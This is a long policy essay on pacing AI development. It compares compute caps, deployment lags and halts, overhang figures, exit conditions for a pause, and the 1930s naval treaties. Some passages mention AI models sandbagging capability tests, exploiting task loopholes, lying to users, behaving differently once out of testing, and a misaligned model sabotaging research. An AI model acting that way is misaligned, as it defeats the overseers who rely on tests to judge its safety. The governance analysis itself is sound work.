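In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a simpler rule that would limit each company to using 15% of its compute for capability research. Most of the plan concerns how outsiders would check whether a company was complying.

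The company would log the user, chip type and hours for every job on its chips, and add up the hours in a unit such as H100-equivalents. AI and human reviewers would then separate the jobs that improve capabilities from those that don't, counting work that advances both safety and capabilities as capability research. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capability research. An independent auditor would check the report. Larsen and Dean call these reports verified compute allocation disclosures.

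An example compares a company before and after it moves compute away from capability research. The columns don't quite add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to spend it setting up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

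### What a cap on research stores up

When the cap ended, the company in the example could raise capability research from 19% back to 64% of its compute, a 3.4-fold increase. The switch might take only days or weeks, because the chips would already be installed and running. The main obstacle would be the loss of customers' payments, since the switch would take away nearly two-thirds of the computing power that served them. The company might prefer to switch gradually, unless it feared that a competitor would switch at once.

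The chip stock would also have grown 2.6-fold over the year, so once a one-year cap ended, research compute would be 8.8 times as large as on the cap's first day (3.4 × 2.6). Only the 3.4-fold increase would come suddenly, since the company would have received the 2.6-fold increase during the year, as 19% of a growing stock.

In a pause, by contrast, every new chip adds to the gap. The next table shows the overhang in effective compute if chips grow 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold a year where research continues freely. The figures for caps assume that training runs shrink in proportion to research compute, that companies apply new methods as they find them, and that capability research took 64% of compute before the cap. These figures are upper limits, because a company's older models might at first be better than anything it could train under the cap.

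| Rule | After one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt to frontier training only | 7.8 | 61 | 475 |
| Halt to all capability research | 2.6 | 6.8 | 18 |
| Capability research capped at 19% | Up to 3.4 | Up to 3.4 | Up to 3.4 |
| Capability research capped at 15% | Up to 4.3 | Up to 4.3 | Up to 4.3 |
| Capability research capped at 5% | Up to 13 | Up to 13 | Up to 13 |

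Slowing AI development doesn't always store up less overhang than stopping it. If everyone obeyed a halt to all capability research, nobody would find new methods, and the overhang after a year would consist only of that year's new chips. A cap could leave a larger overhang than that after a year. The halt's overhang becomes larger than that of the 15% and 19% caps during the second year, and larger than that of the 5% cap during the third. A halt that stops only training leaves a far larger overhang than any of the caps after two years, because better algorithms accumulate along with the chips.

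The overhang stops growing under a fixed percentage cap because the rule cuts research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before. The example company would return to its old amount of research compute after about 15 months with a 19% cap, or 18 months with a 15% cap.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A single cut in the level of compute would therefore delay progress, which would later return to its old rate. The model assumes that AI can't cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone. If it could, the effect of a cap would probably wear off faster.

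Regulators who wanted a lasting slowdown would have to lower the cap repeatedly or slow the growth of the chip stock. To hold research compute at its first-day level, a 19% cap would have to fall to 7.3% after one year and 2.8% after two. Lifting the cap could then increase research compute 8.8-fold at once after one year and 23-fold after two, compared with 3.4-fold at the start. A falling training cap involves the same trade-off.

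Research wouldn't necessarily speed up as much as its compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same researchers, 3.4 times as much compute would make progress 1.7 times as fast. If AI systems running on that compute did all the research, labour would also grow 3.4-fold, and progress would be 3.4 times as fast. The second case is more worrying because companies would be most eager to lift a cap when AI could do most of the research.

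A cap on research also doesn't address Davidson's objection that the stock of chips would keep growing. He estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion five times faster. At that rate, an explosion after a one-year cap would be about twice as fast as one at the start of the cap, and one after a three-year cap would be about seven times as fast. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this danger for international agreements, which might last for decades. They consider it less important for rules the US adopts alone, which they expect to provide about a year before China catches up.

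### Keeping the newest models out of research

A deployment lag limits which models companies may use to help with AI research, without removing any chips. In the August proposal's version, companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

Such a rule would do little to slow a company whose models contribute little to its research. It would slow research much more once AI did most of the work and nine months of progress made it much better at that work. Lifland and colleagues count this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would expect the rule to be only a small burden. Customers would also get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, so the public would have more time to react. It would also be longer before a misaligned model had any opportunity to sabotage research or shape its successor.

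Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a much shorter wait. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for slower progress without a halt to training, and argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but includes a speed limit among five principles for legislation. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version of this wait.

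Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of an intelligence explosion. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because every new generation of models has to go through one. They are still well below the year or two that Amodei hopes for, because researchers can keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse.

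A wait before internal use needs precise rules about when it begins. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that it begin when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a set number of days, staff may then use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems, such as those that appear when many AI agents work together, take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to fight a model that was already causing damage.

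A lag builds up a supply of trained models that companies may not yet use for research, and a longer lag builds up a larger supply. If effective compute kept growing 15-fold a year, a nine-month lag would leave the newest model with 7.6 times the effective compute of the best model allowed to help with research. Under Amodei's proposal, the difference would be about 1.6-fold to 2-fold. A company could start using its newest model for research on the day the rule ended, but it would have no spare chips to add. If it had already released that model, the public would see research speed up from then on but no sudden jump in capability.

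Governments could instead make companies wait before starting a training run, but that would leave a larger backlog. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that algorithmic overhang would build up during the wait and that other developers could steal the unused methods. For the same reason, annawang would let training continue, and adds that developers would submit fewer versions for testing if each submission held up their training.

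### Caps or lags?

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge the two policies about equally good. They slightly prefer caps but say that could easily change. A cap slows research immediately, because experiments need chips regardless of which model is helping researchers. A lag has more of its effect later and changes which models a company relies on. Lifland and Dean would use both if politics were no obstacle. Otherwise, they would support whichever had a much better chance of passing.

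Lifland and Dean were responding to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who prefers to block companies from using new models internally. They say Hubinger mostly has in mind a system in which the block depends on a risk assessment, while they compare each rule on its own. Overhang is some reason to favor Hubinger's view, because a cap leaves a company able to triple its research compute in a few weeks, while a lag leaves no large group of chips ready to return to research.

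The choice of what to limit depends largely on what has been speeding up AI research. METR estimated in November that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If so, limiting which models researchers may use would address the main cause. But Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips, and that METR's figure includes some acceleration caused by those chips. After correcting for this, he puts AI's share below 50% and concludes that limits on research compute look better.

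His formula also shows why the effects come at different times. Suppose nine-month-old models make research labour half as productive as the newest ones would. A lag would then slow progress to 68% of its usual speed, while the cut from 64% to 19% of compute would slow it to 58% even if labour stayed the same. Later, the newest models might make labour ten times as productive as the old ones do. The lag would then slow progress to 28%. The cap alone would slow it that much only if it also left much less computing power for AI researchers to run on.

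Governments would still have to audit compute under a lag. Lifland points out that a company could run a forbidden model on chips the auditors don't know about, or do its research with a competitor's newest public model. Auditors would therefore need a complete count of the company's chips and a way to tell its research from its customers' work, much as they would for a cap.

### The case for choosing a speed

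In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, makes a political argument for slowing AI development rather than stopping it. He considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume it in a worse position. Pacing lets a government speed up or slow down AI development as institutions become better or worse at coping.

Leicht separates this from the question of whether a particular model is safe. A new model may arrive while companies are still fixing the security holes found with the last one, and passing a law may take longer than building a new generation of models. Slower progress would help in both cases, even if the government set no safety standards. He adds that slower progress could also benefit the industry, because a government that felt it was losing control might otherwise take over the AI companies.

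He expects politicians to slow AI before long. If nobody has prepared a good method, he thinks they will choose a crude one, such as shutting down one or two companies or ordering that all compute go to customers. He recommends preparing three kinds of rule and combining them in sequence: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress they may make in a given time.

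The comparison with a halt supports Leicht's argument when restrictions last several years, because the overhang levels off under a fixed cap but keeps growing under a halt. The support is weaker for a halt that covers both research and training but lasts no more than a year. He also assumes that a government could loosen the limits gradually, but a court could strike down a cap on research as suddenly as a ban on training.

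*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* gives a different reason for recommending rules that governments can adjust. Nobody knows exactly when slower progress will matter most, so a complete halt could easily come at the wrong time. The essay suggests a cap that rises at an adjustable rate, or a tax on research compute that the government could raise or lower. A rising cap would also return the chips to use in small steps.

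### Too weak, or too easy to relabel

Pacing may not slow AI enough. Lifland and colleagues themselves say that a constant cap on research would gain most of its extra time while AI was still fairly weak. They would rather have that time late in an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greater and stronger models could help with safety research. They would eventually prefer to limit the risk each company may take, but in their example this lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75% only to around 40%.

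Slowing capability research may add little safety beyond what a company could gain by moving chips from customers to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a company that can take chips for safety research from either its customers or its capability research. If the chips come from customers and most of the safety work happens early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best tested rule that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. Taking chips only from customers would not change when capabilities arrive, so no overhang would build up. The AI Futures Project's proposals would instead give most of the freed chips to customers. Gan's result depends on how much safety knowledge extra compute can produce, and regulators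 who doubt that it can produce much have more reason to slow capability research as well.

Companies could also keep doing the same research under another name. Leicht thinks limits on inputs look fairly easy to game. On their plan's website, Dean and Larsen list several ways to game them, including using computing power outside the company and labeling capability research as something else. They note that research can be mislabeled without deliberate lying, as staff learn which descriptions keep a project out of the capped category. They would require companies to state explicitly that they aren't doing these things, in reports that carry legal liability.

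Dean and Larsen believe extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if a company was trying hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all its compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21% for capability research, and one with a 5% cap could be using 11%. Stricter caps are therefore harder to enforce, because the possible excess is larger relative to what they permit. Cheating would reduce the overhang only by undoing part of the slowdown, since the company would already be using some of the chips it was supposed to have given up.

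Safety standards have a similar weakness. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) objects to rules that halt a company only when it can't show that its model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to show this convincingly for a dangerous model, so auditors under commercial pressure might approve models on weak evidence. Such rules might also halt a company too late, after it has discovered algorithms that others could steal.

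Other critics distrust the people proposing to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public, so it has a large financial interest in how the rules turn out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's legal proposals but calls even the safety standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate".

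## How should a pause be lifted?

A pause can end on a date fixed in advance, by a single decision, in steps, or because the rules collapse. Ending it in steps releases the overhang gradually, while the other three endings make the whole 216-fold gap from the three-year example available at once.

A fixed end date makes it easiest for developers to use the gap quickly. They could order chips, keep their research teams together and plan large training runs for the first legal day. Investors who knew the date would have good reason to keep paying for data centres in the meantime. But a fixed date also prevents emergency powers from quietly becoming permanent. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), suggests sunset clauses for the institutions that enforce a slowdown because he worries they could gain too much power. A law with such a clause could raise the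 limits in steps before it expired, so that they wouldn't all be lifted on one day.

A single decision to lift the pause is harder for companies to prepare for, since nobody knows when it will come, and it lets governments wait until safety research progresses. But the outcome then depends on one judgement. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause in which researchers solve the safety problem. He would reapply restrictions at every new level of capability, with a realistic way to earn permission for the next one.

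A pause ends most dangerously if it collapses, because developers would then use the gap without any tests and probably while racing each other. Plan A proposes that countries destroy each other's chips at that moment to shrink the gap.

### Releasing a 216-fold gap

Suppose governments end the three-year halt by letting permitted capability rise tenfold a year, measured in effective compute. That is somewhat slower than the recent growth of 15-fold a year. If g is the yearly growth in what chips and known algorithms would allow,

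overhang after t years = 216 × (g ÷ 10)^t

The table shows how the result depends on which inputs start growing again during the release.

| What resumes during the release | g | Overhang after one year | Overhang after two years | Years until the gap closes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Growth of the chip stock | 2 | 43 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| Algorithmic research | 3 | 65 | 19 | 4.5 |
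| Both | 6 | 130 | 78 | 10.5 |

The gap closes in about 2.3 years if chips and research stay frozen, but takes about 10.5 years if both resume at once. By then, permitted capability would be 33 billion times its starting level, and developers would long since have either built superintelligence or run into some other limit. If both resume, a release slower than sixfold a year would never close the gap, because possible capability would grow faster than permitted capability.

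The order in which governments lift the limits therefore matters as much as the speed. They could allow larger training runs first, restart chip production once the gap was small, and free algorithmic research last. Research should probably come last because new methods are almost impossible to withdraw and because the pace of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain of the three. If algorithms improved 10-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, resuming research alone would keep the gap at 216 for as long as the release lasted.

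This order also reduces the danger if the agreement collapses partway through. If it collapsed after one year of releases, developers could jump 22-fold if both inputs were still frozen, compared with 130-fold if both had resumed.

The gap reached 216-fold only because nobody froze chip production or research during the halt. Governments would have to impose both restrictions just when companies expected relief from the old one, which would be harder than keeping a freeze that already existed. If chip production had stopped on the first day of the halt, the gap would be 27-fold and a release at the same speed would take 1.4 years.

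Regulators might allow an increase of about 3.2-fold every six months, which would close the frozen gap at the fifth step. They could do this by raising the cap in FLOP or approving methods that developers hadn't yet been allowed to use. Changing both at once would be risky, since a scale-dependent algorithm may show its full advantage only in a large run. Regulators would learn more by approving a method at the existing run size before raising the cap.

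### Conditions for the next step

The simplest condition for lifting a pause is a capability test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the "if-then" commitments the company adopted in 2023, which required stronger safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in the biology needed to make weapons. Regulators could similarly raise a cap as long as new models stayed below a dangerous level of ability, and stop when one came close. Once models are capable of causing a catastrophe, though, regulators also need evidence about whether they would cause one, which a capability test doesn't provide.

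A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop the model from causing one, or that the model wouldn't try. The first argument gets harder to make as models become more capable, so later steps would depend on the other two. Carlsmith thinks that AI companies should have to provide safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal for them to proceed until a neutral third party certifies those cases.

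Other proposals would limit the risk itself. Lifland and colleagues suggest that independent assessors estimate the danger from each company, under a rule, for example, that companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month. They like the incentives this creates. Companies could agree to use algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient, because this would lower all their risk estimates, and companies with a strong safety case could move ahead faster.

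But a risk of 1% a month adds up. A company that stayed at the limit would run an 11% risk of causing an existential catastrophe over one year, 25% over the 2.3-year release, and 72% over the 10.5-year release. If five companies were each at the limit and their risks were independent, their combined risk would be 45% in one year. Lifland and colleagues offer the 1% figure only as an example, but a real limit would have to cover the whole industry and be much lower, or fall over time.

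The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence sets a much broader test. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

The statement doesn't define consensus or give a way to measure public support. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Most respondents gave a lower figure, but few people would call that a consensus on safety. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo.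 A poll could also measure support for lifting the ban, but governments would first have to decide what share was enough and whether the public in every member country had to agree.

### Who would judge the evidence?

Within one country, a regulator can lift the pause. In the arrangement Carlsmith describes, a company submits its safety case to a government body that doesn't build AI and has rules against leaking trade secrets. Companies continue to compete, and the officials who approve a model don't control it. US aviation regulators similarly certify aircraft without making any.

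Carlsmith sees no equivalent between rival countries. Suppose the United States had to show an international body the methods behind its next model to get permission for it. If some of the body's staff were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, American officials would assume that the methods would leak and that a covert Chinese project might use them. Each approval could therefore help someone break the agreement.

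Scher and colleagues partly accept this problem in their draft treaty, which would let inspectors from both countries see the code and data of monitored runs but not take copies away. That may be tolerable while the cap is low and runs use only approved methods. As the cap rose towards the frontier, the same inspections would expose the industry's most valuable methods. Under Plan A, nearly everything is published, which avoids arguments about leaks but means the leading country gives up its lead in algorithms. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems might evaluate secret evidence without revealing it, though he doesn't claim to have a solution.

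Even if the United States and China saw the same evidence, they might disagree about it. In Plan A, countries ban a training practice when a majority of them consider it unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that the United States and China would both accept any formal procedure, because neither would want other countries to cast the deciding vote.

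Under the draft treaty, neither country can lift the pause without the other's agreement. This protects the limits from a government that suddenly wants to relax them, but it also lets either country keep them in place for reasons unrelated to safety. A country that was behind in AI might prefer a permanent pause if lifting it would help its rival more, and the rival could then escape the limits only by leaving the treaty.

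### If the tests are gamed or never passed

Developers who want a higher cap have reason to make their models look weak on capability tests and safe on behavioural ones. Lifland and colleagues suggest combining many benchmarks into one index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and keeping some of the questions private. Private questions help when a developer would otherwise train on them to raise its score, but they help less when the developer wants a low score, because a model can fail private questions as easily as public ones. Assessors would need access to internal models and enough time to bring out abilities that a quick test might miss.

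Safety evidence is easier to distort. Scher and colleagues note that models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to stop them, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so afterwards. Risk estimates also depend heavily on who makes them. Lifland and colleagues concede that a system based on subjective assessments works less well than simpler compute limits when the government is incompetent or malicious.

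A company can also rewrite a test to avoid having to pass it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's original policy included a commitment to pause development. The company later dropped it. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A law or treaty would bind competitors to the same conditions, which would remove that excuse. But a government that feared a covert foreign project could make the same argument for weakening a treaty.

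The opposite danger is a test so strict that nobody passes it. Aguirre (2025) proposes in *Keep the Future Human* that an international agency could raise its limit on computation if that were safe, and mentions provable safety guarantees as a possible standard. Nobody can currently prove such guarantees for a frontier model. Supporters of strict tests could reply that this is a reason to wait.

Carlsmith replies that waiting does harm too. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence could eliminate both dangers, another year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight future generations get. He expects safety research to easily achieve that each year for several years, though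 perhaps not for decades.

One principle is to lift a limit once another year of waiting would no longer reduce the risk enough to justify the delay, even if some danger remained. This is sensible but hard to apply, because assessors who can't agree whether the risk is 10% or 50% won't be able to tell whether it fell by half a percentage point last year.

A strict test is also much safer if chips and algorithms are both frozen, because the gap then stays the same size however long the tests take. If both grow as in the example, each extra year of waiting multiplies the gap by six, which would make the jump six times larger if the agreement collapsed. It also adds about nine months to an orderly release. Carlsmith would let the standards change with circumstances. If unapproved projects were catching up, he thinks it might make sense to approve a model that a more secure agreement would reject.

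### What existing plans say about exit

Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They list possible conditions for lifting it but leave the details open to debate:

- Safety researchers would have a record, over several years, of solving problems in making AI do what people intend.
- Experts would agree that the methods work for superintelligence.
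- Governments would have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
- The world would have a single, cautious AI project under global monitoring.

World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and international instability before lifting a pause. Each extra condition is another reason to keep the limits in place, and the draft doesn't say which conditions are essential.

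The treaty has some provisions that a gradual release could use. Its technical body would test models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds needed changing, and members would review the whole agreement every three years. But the draft has no schedule for raising the 10^24 FLOP cap and doesn't say which limit to lift first. If the cap rose tenfold a year, it would reach the size of the largest known training run in 2.7 years, even without counting better algorithms. Scher and colleagues divide the path to superintelligence into six stages and write only one sentence about the last, "safe implementation of superintelligence".

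The draft gives far more detail on how a country can leave. The country must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other members could still use force if it then tried to build superintelligence. Giving up the hardware would remove the country's overhang before it could be used, but a government that wanted to race would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and point to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They also expect that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a covert project succeeding and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

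*A Narrow Path*, another plan for avoiding extinction from AI, has three phases. Countries would first pass laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then create international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing. In the third phase, scientists would learn how to measure intelligence and design AI that stays under human control. The plan's summary doesn't include a test for whether the science is ready or explain what happens to the limits after 20 years.

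Plan A says the most about a gradual exit, because its limits rise throughout. Its long hold before superintelligence gives governments a definite point at which to demand stronger evidence. But Plan A lets the chip stock grow during the hold, which leaves more compute to release afterwards.

### The naval treaties that lapsed in 1936

The naval treaties between the world wars show what happened when an international cap ended without any condition being met. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. A new battleship could weigh no more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The five countries also agreed, with a few exceptions, to build no new battleships for ten years. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended this pause to the end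 of 1936.

Navies put their effort into whatever the rules still allowed. The 1922 treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so countries built many at the maximum of 10,000 tons until the London treaty limited their number too. Italy built some well over the limit. The United States and Japan each converted two unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. No treaty stopped engineers from improving the aircraft, which went from slow biplanes to fast monoplanes.

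Japan wanted the right to a fleet as large as Britain's or the United States', and in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. Britain started building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty's limits expired. That November, after three years of design work, Japan started building the *Yamato*, which was almost twice the old maximum weight and carried 18-inch guns. The United States completed ten battleships between 1941 and 1944.

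Countries had clearly saved up plans, but they couldn't build the ships quickly. The first of the British ships took almost four years to complete, and the *Yamato* took four. Britain's armour industry had shrunk so much that the navy ordered armour plate from Czechoslovakia. This fits the argument that a long pause weakens an industry and slows its recovery.

The comparison with the naval treaties works best for a halt to chip production, because the treaties limited the ships themselves. It is much weaker for a training cap, because the chips would already be installed and running when the cap expired, and developers could combine them for a larger run within weeks.

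The American fleet of 1945 is poor evidence of overhang. The United States added 17 large *Essex*-class carriers because it was fighting the Second World War. In the early 1930s, its navy had been smaller than the treaties allowed because Congress wouldn't pay for more ships. Naval aircraft are a closer parallel to algorithms, because they kept improving while battleship construction stopped. American carrier planes later sank the *Yamato* and its sister ship, the *Musashi*.

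A treaty that froze today's shares of computing power would leave the United States with several times as much as China, a bigger gap than the one that made Japan withdraw. China might tolerate that during an emergency, but its reason to withdraw would grow as the years passed.

Britain, the United States and France prepared for a partial failure. In March 1936 they signed a new treaty that limited battleship guns to 14 inches, with a clause that would raise the limit to 16 if Japan or Italy hadn't accepted the lower one by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. In 1938 the three countries also raised the maximum weight of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. For two years after Japan left, the remaining members loosened their limits in steps instead of dropping them all at once, until war ended the arrangement in 1939. The draft AI treaty includes penalties for a country that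 leaves, but has no similar clause for what the others may then build.

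## Is it better to pause early or late?

The size of the overhang at the end of a pause depends partly on when the pause began. An early pause would hold AI at about its present level, while a late one would begin when AI was about to take over AI research. People who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about which is better, because they want to use the extra time for different things and differ on whether governments could pause more than once.

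### The case for waiting

Much of the case for waiting comes from people who opposed pausing at all in 2023. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that safety researchers make progress by testing their methods on real models and correcting what goes wrong. A pause that year would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general AI to study, and Belrose thought their theories from that period had done very little to help control powerful AI.

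Belrose also expected any realistic pause to exempt hardware, because graphics chips have many other uses. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling every 2.5 years, and at that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. The total computing power of the world's AI chips now grows that much in about three years, because companies are buying more chips as well as better ones.

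Two other essays from 2023 added political worries. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, saw a considerable chance that a pause would become an indefinite ban. Holden Karnofsky, in *We're not ready*, thought the world was far from ready even for the first models that could cause a catastrophe, but he feared that calling for an immediate pause would produce a partial one, with rules in only some countries.

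Belrose's argument about research is weaker now, since a pause would leave researchers with far stronger models than GPT-4. The argument could also always justify waiting longer, because the next model will always be more useful to study than the last. People who want to delay a pause today usually say what they are waiting for. According to Carlsmith, the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in 2026 that people now alive would gain from a pause of a few years at most, starting once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. A reader of *AI risk timelines*, a LessWrong post, would wait until AI had automated safety research or made it about ten times faster. Another reader asked why anyone should expect AI to automate safety research before it causes a catastrophe.

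Extra time may also be more valuable shortly before AI reaches top-expert level. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* describes an 18-month scenario in which the first half of the progress towards that level takes about 15 months and the second half only three. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. If that is roughly right, an extra year then would be far more valuable than an extra year now.

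The political argument for waiting is that governments may get only one chance to pause. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who wants a pause as soon as possible, describes this view in *AI pause* (2026) as a belief in limited "pausing credit". On this view, a few months of pause used now will not be available later. If AI then seems harmless, the public may also turn against safety measures in general.

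One of her readers replied that the real limit is usually a country's lead over rivals that don't pause. Lifland and colleagues put the US lead over China at about four to eight months. A halt by American companies would extend this lead to about a year, since much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. A country that pauses alone can therefore use up its lead before the dangerous period begins. This is a good reason for the United States not to pause alone too early, but it applies much less to a pause that China joins.

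### The case for acting early

An early pause needs less enforcement. *The Closing Window*, by MIRI researcher Peter Barnett, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett assumes rules like those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues: a training cap, monitored data centres, tracking of new chips and limits on research. People could still run existing models, because he thinks these models are not catastrophically dangerous.

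He uses "catastrophically dangerous" to describe a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. The treaty's rules work best if nobody has trained such a model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so once a dangerous one exists, governments have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem. The best openly available models fit into about one terabyte, and training leaves many copies on different chips. Even a government that had destroyed every copy could not prove to a rival that it had done so. Barnett therefore thinks it would be much easier to prevent such a model from being trained than to contain it afterwards.

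He identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates how easily governments could undo each one.

| How hard to undo | Developments |
| --- | --- |
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can operate without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training spread over many small clusters; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; more countries with power over AI |
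| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; lobbying by AI companies; countries refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

Several of these are already under way. Chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales. In March 2026, according to Barnett, prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. That sum would buy roughly 80,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train one model across distant sites, and companies are racing to automate their own research.

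Barnett gives no estimate of how much time is left. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. That is sensible advice about irreversible steps, but it doesn't settle when to stop training, because the same reasoning would have applied in 2023 and will still apply next year if nothing has gone wrong by then.

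Some conditions also remain favourable. Most AI computing power is still in large data centres, and Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. The advantage of acting before AI automates its own research is disappearing faster. METR estimates that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests this automation has begun, although AI doesn't yet do all the work.

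Waiting could make a pause politically easier or harder. Carlsmith expects that political will might grow dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. But AI companies also gain money and influence as they grow, and people come to depend on their products. *Stop AI now*, a 2026 essay, argues that stopping gets harder every day for these reasons. A later pause would also require governments to hold back a far more valuable technology.

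Grace thinks an early pause would make another one more likely, because many people now believe that AI can't be paused at all. After a first pause, governments would have the machinery ready and the public would have seen it work. One reader objected that measures against Covid-19 did not clearly prepare people for the next pandemic, since many came to resent them. Others answered that a pause on AI research would disturb daily life much less than a lockdown. Another reader saw a 50-50 chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely, and thought it might discredit the idea if it let China catch up or if opponents could show that it had reduced little immediate risk.

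### What a few years would cost

Carlsmith supports restraint but doesn't expect it to last for decades. He thinks a large group of countries could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody would build AI capable of ending the world. Algorithmic progress limits how long that confidence can last. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a rogue project with 10% of a paused leader's compute would catch up in just over two years, and one with 1% would catch up in about four and a half.

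He is more hopeful about cooperation than people who compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, a country sees a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. The country has good reason to race if its rival is racing. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so even a selfish government may do better by holding back too. The choice therefore depends heavily on what each country expects of the other. This gives some support to acting early, because several more years of open racing would make each government less likely to trust the other's restraint.

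Carlsmith accepts that restraint could do harm:

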